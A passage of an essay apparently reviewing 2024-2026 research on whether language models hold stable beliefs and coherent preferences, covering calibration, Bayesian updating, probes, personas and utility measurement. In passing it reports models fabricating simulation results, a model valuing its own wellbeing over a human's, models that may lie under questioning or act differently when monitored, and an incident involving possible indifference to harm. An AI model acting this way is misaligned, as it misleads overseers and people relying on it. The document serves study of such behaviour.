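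*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. They would have lost far fewer points by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low.

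This is compatible with Kumaran, who found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer. A model can commit more often when it is confident and still commit far too often. Its confidence would then help an observer predict which answers it withholds, even though its decisions did not depend on the size of the penalty.

Some studies that compare models' statements with their actions don't observe any actions. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes earlier work that asked models for an opinion and then asked which action they would take, and the answers often didn't match. However, a model's prediction of its own action is another statement, and may itself be wrong. The bets and searches are better evidence because the model actually had to choose.

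### Revising a belief when evidence arrives

A belief should also respond to evidence. Bayes' rule says by how much. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is some new evidence, then

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having diabetes and is then told that the patient is constantly thirsty. It also estimates that 60% of people with diabetes have this symptom and 15% of people without it do. By these estimates, out of 100 similar patients, 12 would be thirsty and diabetic (60% of 20) and 12 would be thirsty but not diabetic (15% of 80). Half of the thirsty patients would have diabetes, so the model's belief should rise from 20% to 50%.

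Another way to do the calculation is to multiply the odds. The symptom is four times as common among people with diabetes, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or even odds.

Pal and colleagues included a diabetes-related test of updating in the first version of their paper. They compared the probability each model stated after seeing the evidence with the correct update of its earlier probability. The average difference was as large as 30% for some models. Pal and colleagues dropped the test from the revised version.

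A gap like this shows that the model's numbers are inconsistent, but not which are wrong. If the model in the example said 30% after learning about the thirst, it may have updated too little. But 30% would be right if 35% of people without diabetes had the symptom. The model may have used a figure close to that in its estimate, then given a poor answer when asked for the figure directly.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a 2026 paper from Apple by Chen, Jörke and colleagues, presents evidence that models' numbers can be wrong in this way. They measured how far models' updates departed from Bayes' rule when the models received evidence by different methods. With some methods the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact calculation did. The researchers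 conclude that the probabilities models assign to the world are inaccurate. In the diabetes example, a model that said 15% when the truth was 35% would do better to ignore Bayes' rule and answer 30% than to apply it and answer 50%.

A model can therefore break Bayes' rule and still have a useful belief. But the belief is harder to predict, because an observer who knew the model's starting probability and saw the new evidence would expect the wrong answer.

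Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether larger models update more consistently with the theorem. They worked directly with the probabilities that a model assigns to text. In one example, they measured how likely the model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after adding that the speaker preferred to read social observers. They also measured the probability the model assigned to that remark if the author was Shakespeare, and if it was Austen. Under Bayes' theorem, these last two probabilities determine how much the remark should have changed the odds between the two authors.

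The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the changes in log odds that Bayes' rule predicts and the changes that actually occur. It was positive for every model and generally rose with size, for example from 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient's correlation with the log of parameter count was 0.906.

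All the models also reacted too weakly. For the larger Llama model, the logarithm of the odds typically moved only 46% as far as it should have. In the diabetes example, a reaction that weak would mean the thirst multiplied the odds by about 1.9 instead of 4, and the model's belief rose to 32% instead of 50%. The coefficient doesn't penalise this, since a model whose log odds always moved half as far as they should would get a perfect score.

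The largest model in the study had only about 15 billion parameters, and none of the models had received the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Imran and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of a phrase may not be the belief a model acts on. A model might assign "Jane Austen" a high probability partly because the name is common.

### Remembering a secret

A belief that changes for no reason is little use for prediction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested stability by having models play a version of twenty questions. A model saw a list of ten numbers or ten things, secretly picked one, and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model that was trying to guess it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so the question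 didn't affect the original game.

The models' answers changed during almost every game. This table gives the share of turns on which they changed:

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

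An automatic judge found no contradictions among GPT-4o's answers to the guesser, so the guesser would have had no idea that the secret was changing. Luo and colleagues had turned off random word choice for the models without reasoning, so the changes must have come mostly from the growing text of the conversation.

These results concern a choice more than a belief about the world. A model that has to judge a patient's kidneys can work out roughly the same answer each time from the patient's profile. A model that has to pick a number from a list can't work out its choice again unless it has written it down, because nothing in the list makes one number the right answer. It may never have picked a number, and may just name one that fits its previous answers whenever somebody asks. Luo and colleagues found that models could keep to a choice when it was stated in the conversation.

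The result matters more for intentions, because a plan that a model forms but doesn't write down may not last until its next reply. An observer who inferred the plan from one reply could then be wrong about what the model intends in the next.

### Playing against an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied beliefs that models could work out from evidence. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose between A and B, and each player's points depend on what both chose. The opponent might choose A 70% of the time, and the model had to infer this from the opponent's past moves.

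The researchers compared what the models said about the opponent with estimates from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. These estimates were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, which concerned a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the network.

Early in a game, the internal estimates also responded to new moves in a more Bayesian way than the stated ones. But by round 10 of the simplest game, the correlation between the internal updates and the ideal ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. It fell that far by the third turn in a form of poker and in a hidden-identity game called The Chameleon. The internal estimates also responded less and less to new evidence.

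The models made poor use of what they had inferred. In the simplest game, they would have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best reply to their internal estimate of the opponent. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The models also did not fully use the estimates they stated.

However, such an internal estimate may not be a belief. Sobotka and colleagues trained each probe to predict the truth about the opponent, so it extracts the most accurate estimate it can, whether or not the model uses that information. As a check, they trained a similar classifier on the game record alone. It did much worse than the probes on most tasks, but nearly as well at estimating how often the opponent chose A. For that task, the model may have stored only the past moves, and the probe may have averaged them.

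They also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its play would change. In the simplest game, pushing that activity towards a different estimate of the opponent shifted the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the estimates affect what the model does, but not strongly.

Some of the poor play may have had nothing to do with beliefs. In one game that Sobotka and colleagues give as an example, B earns more than A whatever the opponent does, but the history in the prompt lists A as the model's choice in rounds 2 and 8. If the model made those choices itself, it was misreading the payoffs, and a more accurate belief about the opponent wouldn't have helped.

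### One conversation or several

Models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this by looking for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives one outcome a 60% chance and the only alternative a 50% chance. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 on the first outcome and 50 cents for one that pays $1 on the second. It would spend $1.10 on the two contracts and get back $1 whichever outcome occurred.

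Researchers asked three models about groups of related events to test whether their answers followed rules of probability. For example, a model shouldn't think that a film is more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, they could construct Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee the model a loss) in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, they could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

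Filbry and colleagues infer that the models understand the basic rules of probability but have no lasting record that would keep their answers consistent across conversations. That seems right, though consistency within one conversation is less impressive than it looks. With its earlier answer of 60% in view, a model can subtract to get 40% for the alternative, without having a settled opinion about either outcome.

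The test is also strict. A model that gives an event a 42% chance in one conversation and 44% in another is in principle open to a Dutch book, but an observer could still predict most of its decisions. Flat contradictions are rarer. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions, choosing ones where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow task often did, including on questions about AI safety. Researchers often use such models to study bad behaviour, so some of their findings may not apply to ordinary models.

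### Why beliefs can fail these tests and still predict behaviour

Many of the failures come from models that were old or small by the standards of late 2026. Smolin and Wilder tested whether capability matters and found that beliefs predicted stronger models' behaviour much better than weaker models'. Imran and colleagues found a similar trend among small models.

Pal and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Models that were better at a task tended to act more consistently on it, with an average correlation of 0.51. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although newer and larger Claude models were. None of these studies repeats the Metaculus bets with a model from 2026, so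 they don't show whether stronger models would still bet against their forecasts.

A lack of reasoning is another possible cause. Sobotka and colleagues, for example, told the models to reply with only a single letter. Filbry and colleagues tested this by running the same models with reasoning on and off. The models had to identify invented proteins from the results of experiments, using probabilities stated in the prompt. Without reasoning, their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal.

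Reasoning alone wasn't enough on a harder version that required a computer simulation. The models recognised they needed a simulation, but sometimes reported results from one they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal once it could write and run code.

Reasoning also made GPT-5.5 better at choosing actions in the tests by Sun and colleagues. It clearly helps models calculate, but it is less clear that it makes them act on what they believe. In the twenty questions experiment, reasoning made some models' secrets more stable and others' less so. When Pal and colleagues told the three small models to answer without reasoning step by step, the models became slightly more consistent about when they gave way to a user. Reasoning could even create a mismatch if a model states a probability immediately but reasons at length before acting, because its estimate may change as it reasons.

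Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure. The rules of probability that Filbry and colleagues apply allow no exceptions, whereas Smolin and Wilder ask only whether a belief predicts a model's answers reasonably well. A model whose reported probabilities vary by ten percentage points can constantly fail the first kind of test and still do well on the second. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models broke the rules of probability in many of the same ways as people. When asked repeatedly about the same event, both gave answers that varied most for events they considered neither very likely nor very unlikely. One theory of human judgement explains this by supposing that people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases, so their answers vary even though the underlying belief doesn't.

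Yamin and colleagues partly tested this explanation by applying both standards to the same models. The models' decisions mostly followed their probabilities, even though those probabilities contradicted one another. But a difference in strictness can't explain the worst of Pal and colleagues' results. To pass their search test, a model only had to search more often when it was less sure, a very lenient standard, and some models still showed no such tendency.

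The length of the interaction also seems to matter. Sobotka and colleagues followed the same models from round to round and saw their updating get worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several frontier models became more overconfident during multi-step tasks. Reasoning may delay the decline. In Filbry and colleagues' own version of twenty questions, where the model asked the questions, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning updated its beliefs mostly consistently for up to ten questions. But none of these studies tests whether a latent belief still predicts a model's actions hours into a task.

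The prompts also differ in how much evidence they contain, which has had less attention. Smolin and Wilder's prompts contain all the evidence about a patient or a game, whereas a Metaculus question may be one sentence long, so the model has to supply the evidence from memory. It might recall different facts when it forecasts than when it bets, especially if it has seen a price and recalls facts that would explain it. Experimenters could test this by giving the model the same background article both times and telling it that a random number generator had set the price. If the model still bet against its forecast, neither a change in what it recalled nor deference to the market would be a good explanation.

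## Whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or the persona

Contradictory answers count against a belief only if they come from the same believer, and with a language model it isn't obvious what the believer is. If two doctors put the same patient's risk of kidney disease at 20% and 60%, they disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. If one doctor gave both figures a minute apart, with no new evidence, we would doubt that she had a settled opinion.

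Some of the evidence that models are incoherent depends on what counts as the believer. Filbry and colleagues, for example, found that models were much less consistent across separate conversations than within one. The inconsistency across conversations is incoherence if the trained model holds the beliefs, but only disagreement between believers if each conversation has its own.

Any contradiction between a model's answers could be explained away by attributing each answer to a different believer, but then no answer would help to predict another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman avoid this problem. They look for entities whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and they try not to divide the system more finely than prediction requires.

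### The candidates

Whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or the persona determines which answers have to agree with each other, unless new evidence justifies a change. A persona here is a character that a model takes on, with its own manner, opinions and apparent aims.

| Possible believer | What it is | Answers that have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | All the model's answers, in every conversation |
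| Instance | The weights together with the text of one conversation | Answers in that conversation |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the company switches models partway | Answers before and after the switch |
| Persona in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which the model keeps up one character | Answers in that part |
| Persona across conversations | Whatever in the model produces that character | All answers in that character |

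Chalmers rejects the model as the believer for three reasons. The model is an abstract object that does nothing until a computer runs it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations for one description to fit. Goldstein and Lederman agree about the last point. The computer is also a poor candidate, because a company may send successive messages in one chat to different data centres, and a single chip may handle many chats at once. Chalmers therefore favours the thread, in which each step receives the conversation so far from the step before.

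The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks these steps are too loosely connected for any believer to last through a conversation. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a new doctor at every appointment. Passing on a full transcript doesn't make the next doctor the same person. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, replies that the comparison would be fair only if the next doctor also had the same brain and history of experience. It borrows Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which lasts from click to click although many computers maintain it.

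Beckmann and Butlin add that as a model writes each word, it draws not only on the transcript but also on internal results it stored while processing earlier words. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the new line, which began "His hunger" and ended with "rabbit". If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". For this reason Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread. If the same model moves to another computer, though, it can reread the transcript and rebuild almost exactly the same internal state.

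This is convenient for investigators, who can copy a conversation and question the copy. But a connection between steps doesn't guarantee a lasting belief. In Luo and colleagues' guessing game, the models' unwritten choices kept changing within a single conversation.

### When the character changes

People have written to Chalmers to say that a conscious being emerged during their long conversations with a chatbot. He calls this character Aura. Researchers have since produced similar behaviour by repeatedly asking a model about its own experience. As they did so, the model's internal activity drifted away from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. When they held the activity near that pattern, the model stopped talking like Aura.

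Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how the character persists. They gave Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation and altered the internal results it had stored from its own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. They asked it ten times who it was. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" when the stored results were unaltered and a language model when they were altered. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that the words of a conversation don't completely determine which character answers next.

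If Aura and the assistant have different opinions and aims, an observer might make better predictions by treating them as two believers, one after the other. But Aura remembers everything the assistant heard. If a user mentions a nut allergy before the change to Aura and asks for a recipe after it, we should predict that Aura will leave out nuts. If they are two believers, then most of the assistant's beliefs about the user would have to pass to Aura at once.

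Treating Aura as one believer across all conversations raises a different problem. One user might credibly tell Aura that an event happened while another tells it something inconsistent with that, and the single believer would then accept both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the difference. That may be a good philosophical defence of the view, but it doesn't help anyone predict what Aura will say about the event, which still requires knowing which conversation Aura is in.

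Congdon (2025) argues in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that if one instruction to play a villain can invert a model's apparent beliefs, talk of belief has limited use and the model is only predicting what fits the context. This objection is strong if the instruction changes what the model relies on when it acts, but much weaker if it changes only the dialogue, since a novelist can write a villain's opinions without adopting them.

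### Branching one model into many instances

Smolin and Wilder point out that philosophers can argue about whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or the persona, but experimenters can also measure how far the three agree. They expected partial agreement, because training gives every instance much of the same knowledge, but each instance should also respond to what it has read and worked out.

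They chose 30 cases from each of the three domains and asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely the unknown was, without asking for a number. They sampled five lines of reasoning for each case, then copied each one five times and asked every copy for a probability, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain. If only the model mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

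The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in answers about a case that comes from differences between the lines of reasoning that precede them. Suppose that two lines of reasoning about a patient are equally common. One leads equally often to answers of 10% and 30%, and the other leads equally often to 30% and 50%. The lines average 20% and 40%, each 10 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between lines is 10² = 100. Every answer is also 10 points from the average for its own line, so the variance within lines is 100 too. The intraclass correlation is therefore 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if both lines had the same average, and 1 if each line always led to a single answer and the two answers differed.

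Smolin and Wilder's values were typically around 0.5, so the line of reasoning explained about half of the variation within a case. This may be partly because reasoning that ends by calling a patient low-risk makes a low number more likely. Even so, an observer who has read the reasoning can predict the answer better than one who knows only which model is running.

The correlation is a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers were. Half of the variation would hardly matter if every answer fell between 29% and 31%. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder measured the effect on prediction. They sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. As in their main study, they predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions, but now the evidence came from either the same line of reasoning as the answers they were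 predicting or a different one.

Evidence from a different line usually gave better predictions than guessing, but evidence from the same line was generally better, sometimes by a lot. So it is useful to attribute beliefs to both the model and the instance, for different purposes. Knowing the model may be enough to predict that it will consider an elderly patient with diabetes a higher risk than a healthy young one, but predicting whether it will accept a bet close to its threshold probably requires knowing what it has just written.

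### Gemini told that it is Qwen

In the branching experiment, instances came to differ by reasoning about the same evidence. A prompt can also tell an instance something false about itself. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini went back to calling itself Gemini only after long interrogation and convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training.

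Other roles were much easier to remove. When Gemini was told it could stop role-playing, it usually dropped its MASK roles. It also went back to being Gemini if the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues report what they call anecdotal evidence that obviously fictional characters, and implausible ones such as political figures, didn't take hold in the same way.

The experimenters conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. It may have had this effect when the MASK roles didn't because it was more plausible. Several Google models judged the Qwen prompts much more likely to occur in real use than the MASK prompts.

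Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the instruction to pretend didn't have the same effect. But permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, and it doesn't obviously cancel a plain statement that the model is Qwen. An obedient model that still believed it was Gemini might therefore have given the same answers. A better test would look for consequences that nobody had mentioned. For example, an experimenter could ask the model to write a program that sends questions to another copy of itself, and check which company's service the program contacts.

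### Telling a changed belief from role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for consequences of this kind. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin in 1882, and tested false claims that each persona would have accepted. One was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

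They wrote the claim into the model's own reply, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by it. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They also used a probe of the model's internal activity to score how strongly the model represented the claim as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
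|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers in character, the model imitated Darwin convincingly but seldom defended his errors. Prompts also had little effect on what the model represented as true, even though the prompted model always identified itself as the character. The longer training had much deeper effects. It used a written description of each character's outlook, followed by the model's own reflections in that character. The malicious model isn't strictly comparable, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

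Which training went deepest depends on the measure. Character training made the model stand by false claims slightly more often than malicious training did, but shifted the probe's readings less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Whether the model reasons from the claim is probably the more useful measure for predicting behaviour.

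A conversation can shift these internal readings without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to tell right answers from wrong ones, even when the prompt had told the model to say the opposite of the truth. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot, whose lines Gemma had not written, comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, the classifier scored a denial that the model has conscious experiences as factual. By the end, it scored the claim to have them as factual, while its readings for basic science facts had barely changed.

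A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation cues the model to play a role. If so, role-play can change a model's internals more than Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts did. The two studies used different models and classifiers, but the kind of prompt may also matter. A description of Darwin specifies whom to imitate, whereas a long conversation contains many replies in which the model appears to commit itself.

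There may be no sharp line between a thoroughly played role and a changed belief. An observer can still check how far the change extends. One test is whether it affects actions the role doesn't call for, as it would if an actor playing a poisoner kept real poison at home. Another is whether the change persists after the model is asked to stop playing the role.

### Carrying a belief from test to use

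Evaluators often measure a belief in a short, fresh conversation, but they want to know what the model will do hours into a job, under a different system prompt and after reading thousands of lines of someone else's text. The model doing the job has the same weights, but it is a different instance and may have a different persona. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, for example, fresh copies recognised evidence that the working instance usually missed.

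Lie detection adds another difficulty. Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie may also lie when someone questions it in the same conversation. Testers can ask in a new conversation, where the model has no reason to lie, but the new instance may believe something different. They can partly solve this by copying the conversation just before the model acquires a reason to lie and questioning the copy, but this won't work if the reason is in the opening prompt.

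An evaluator who reports that a model believes something should therefore say whose belief the test measured by giving the model version, the system prompt, the persona and the point in the conversation. The evaluator should also show that the belief carries over from test conversations to ones that resemble real use. Smolin and Wilder's comparison suggests that the evaluator could infer the belief in the first kind of conversation, use it to predict actions in the second, and report how much less accurate the predictions become.

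Some beliefs will persist through a conversation more easily than others. Gemma's representations of basic science survived a conversation that reversed its representations of its own consciousness, and Gemini accepted a false statement about which company had made it. If a model's beliefs about itself are the easiest to change, testing it in a hundred new conversations might show what it believes when it starts work but little about what it will believe hours later.

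## Inferring what a model wants

Knowing exactly what a model believes may not be enough to predict what it will do. Two models might both put a patient's risk of kidney disease at 15%, yet only one recommends screening, because the other minds needless tests more. Alignment researchers therefore need to know what a model wants as well as what it believes. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could have underestimated the harm it could do or been indifferent to it. Better information might stop a model that underestimates the harm, but it won't stop one that is indifferent.

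An observer has to infer both a language model's beliefs and its desires from its actions, whereas biologists know roughly what an animal desires. Smith and colleagues suspect that several combinations of belief and desire may fit the model's behaviour equally well.

### One decision fits many beliefs

Suppose a model recommends screening a patient. Its degree of belief that the patient is ill is *p*, and it considers a missed case *R* times as bad as a false alarm. Skipping the test has an expected loss of *pR* and testing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so screening makes sense if

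*R* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

If a model makes this recommendation while believing the risk is 15%, it must consider a missed case at least about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as a false alarm. A model that believes the risk is only 5% would make the same recommendation if it considered a missed case at least 19 times as bad. The recommendation is therefore consistent with any estimate of the risk above zero, as long as the model considers a missed case bad enough.

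We can tell these explanations apart by giving the model another decision about the same patient, this time with known payoffs. For example, a bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not is worth taking if the model puts the risk of illness at 15%, but not at 5%. Once we have used bets to learn the model's beliefs about many patients, we can infer *R* from its recommendations. If it screens patients whose risk it puts at 15% but not those at 12%, *R* is between about 5.7 and 7.3. Smolin and Wilder's questions allow this kind of comparison, although weaker models don't reliably apply the payoffs in the prompt.

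All this assumes that a point is worth the same to the model whether or not the patient is ill. For people, such assumptions can fail. Someone might value $100 more if she turned out to be ill, because she would have medical bills to pay. If a point is worth *k* times as much to a model when the patient is ill, it should accept a bet at *r* to 1 whenever

*k* × *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > 1

The bets reveal only *k* multiplied by the odds of illness. A belief of 5% with *k* = 3.35 leads to the same bets as a belief of 15% with *k* = 1, so no series of bets on the disease could distinguish them. Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its choices, avoids the problem by assuming that a prize has the same value in every state of the world.

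It seems reasonable to assume that a model values points equally whether or not a patient has kidney disease. The same assumption is less safe when the question concerns the model's own situation. Suppose a tester offers bets on whether anyone is monitoring the conversation. If the model cares about its score mainly when someone will see it, it will bet as though monitoring were more likely than it believes.

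Screening decisions can't show whether a model prefers patients to be healthy. A model that wanted people to be ill might still prefer catching a disease to missing it, and would then make the same recommendations as a model that wanted them well. To tell the two apart, we would need to see a choice that affects whether people become ill, such as whether to recommend a vaccine.

### Inferring costs from diagnoses

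*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* avoids the identification problem by treating each model's reported probability as its belief. The researchers then look for the costs of a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explain the model's diagnoses. They set the cost of a correct diagnosis to zero.

The researchers also asked the models what costs they were using. Combined with the reported probabilities, these stated costs predicted between 24% and 60% of a model's decisions, depending on the model and the question. The inferred costs predicted between 61% and 82%. They were bound to do somewhat better, because the researchers had chosen them to fit the decisions. Even so, a developer who relied on a model's own account of its priorities would often have mispredicted its diagnosis.

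The experiment also tested whether someone can change a model's beliefs without changing its desires. When the researchers put the correct probability of illness in the prompt, a model with fixed priorities should have made the decisions that suited the new number. Instead, the models acted as though they had become more averse to deferring. Predictions of how much the correct probabilities would improve the decisions, which assumed fixed priorities, had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement.

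Telling the models which costs to use had more predictable effects. The expected and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. Most of the remaining discrepancy arose because the models adopted the requested costs only partly or overshot them. An observer can therefore describe these models in terms of beliefs and desires, but can't assume the desires stay the same when the prompt adds information.

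### Choosing between states of the world

A diagnosis shows only how a model weighs a few medical errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences on a much wider range of subjects. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first.

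They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their formula treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ, with a spread of σ:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If one outcome's average utility is 1 point higher than the other's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose it about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they hadn't used for fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

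Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1%.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, which developers should measure and control directly. They offer some evidence that these values guide behaviour: the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering freely, for instance when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. But a model that names a painting is still only answering a question about its preferences.

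### More of a good thing

An agent that follows a utility function always prefers the outcome with the higher utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and A+ is a version of A with more of whatever makes A good. If the agent prefers A+ to A but B to A+, its utility function *U* would have to satisfy

*U*(A+) > *U*(A) > *U*(B) > *U*(A+)

The cycle would make *U*(A+) greater than itself, so no utility function can produce it. Random variation of the kind Mazeika and colleagues allow can produce a cycle among single choices. It can't produce one among the choices a model makes more than half the time, because the model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility in most comparisons of any two outcomes.

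In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for cycles like this. They wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, making a ladder of seven rungs for each outcome. In one ladder, the bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment lasting ten minutes, and the top is ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. Models put the rungs of a ladder in the right order 97.3% of the time.

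The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose more intense happiness over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses less intense happiness. On average, models met this standard all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. In one example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation of the study, the alternative was to save one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose the human's happiness at two points where the happiness increased.

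A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. If it chooses mild happiness over saving the alligator 90% of the time and stronger happiness over saving the alligator 80% of the time, it fails, but it still prefers both to saving the alligator. Its preferences would form a cycle only if the share fell from above half to below half. Sensitivity to order could also cause failures. The researchers turned off random word choice and showed each pair equally often in both orders, so a model that picked the first option whenever a choice was close would score 50% on that pair.

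A model can also pass without distinguishing the rungs if it always chooses the ladder's outcome or always chooses the alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, but its average choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

The results cast more doubt on the idea that models have a perfectly coherent value system than on our ability to predict their choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula that used the height of the rung and the identity of the alternative. On new choices, it scored about 92% on a measure like concordance, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the rungs. The models therefore responded to how good an outcome was, though their preferences often reversed between neighbouring rungs. Such reversals would rarely appear in the *Utility Engineering* test, because three outcomes chosen at random are seldom so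 similar.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that models become more coherent as they get larger. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of scaling can make a language model fully coherent, because choosing the most likely continuation of a text is a different task from choosing the best action. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each of four ways someone might rank A, B and C. When asked to choose between two options, it gives each option the total probability of the rankings that place it above the other.

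| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likelier answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

If the model always gives the likelier answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could exploit this by giving it B, then charging a small fee for each exchange of B for A, A for C, and C for B. The model would end up with B again, having paid three fees. An agent unsure how good each option is could avoid this by working out an average value for each and choosing the highest. Goldstein gives a similar argument that models' probabilities must be open to Dutch books.

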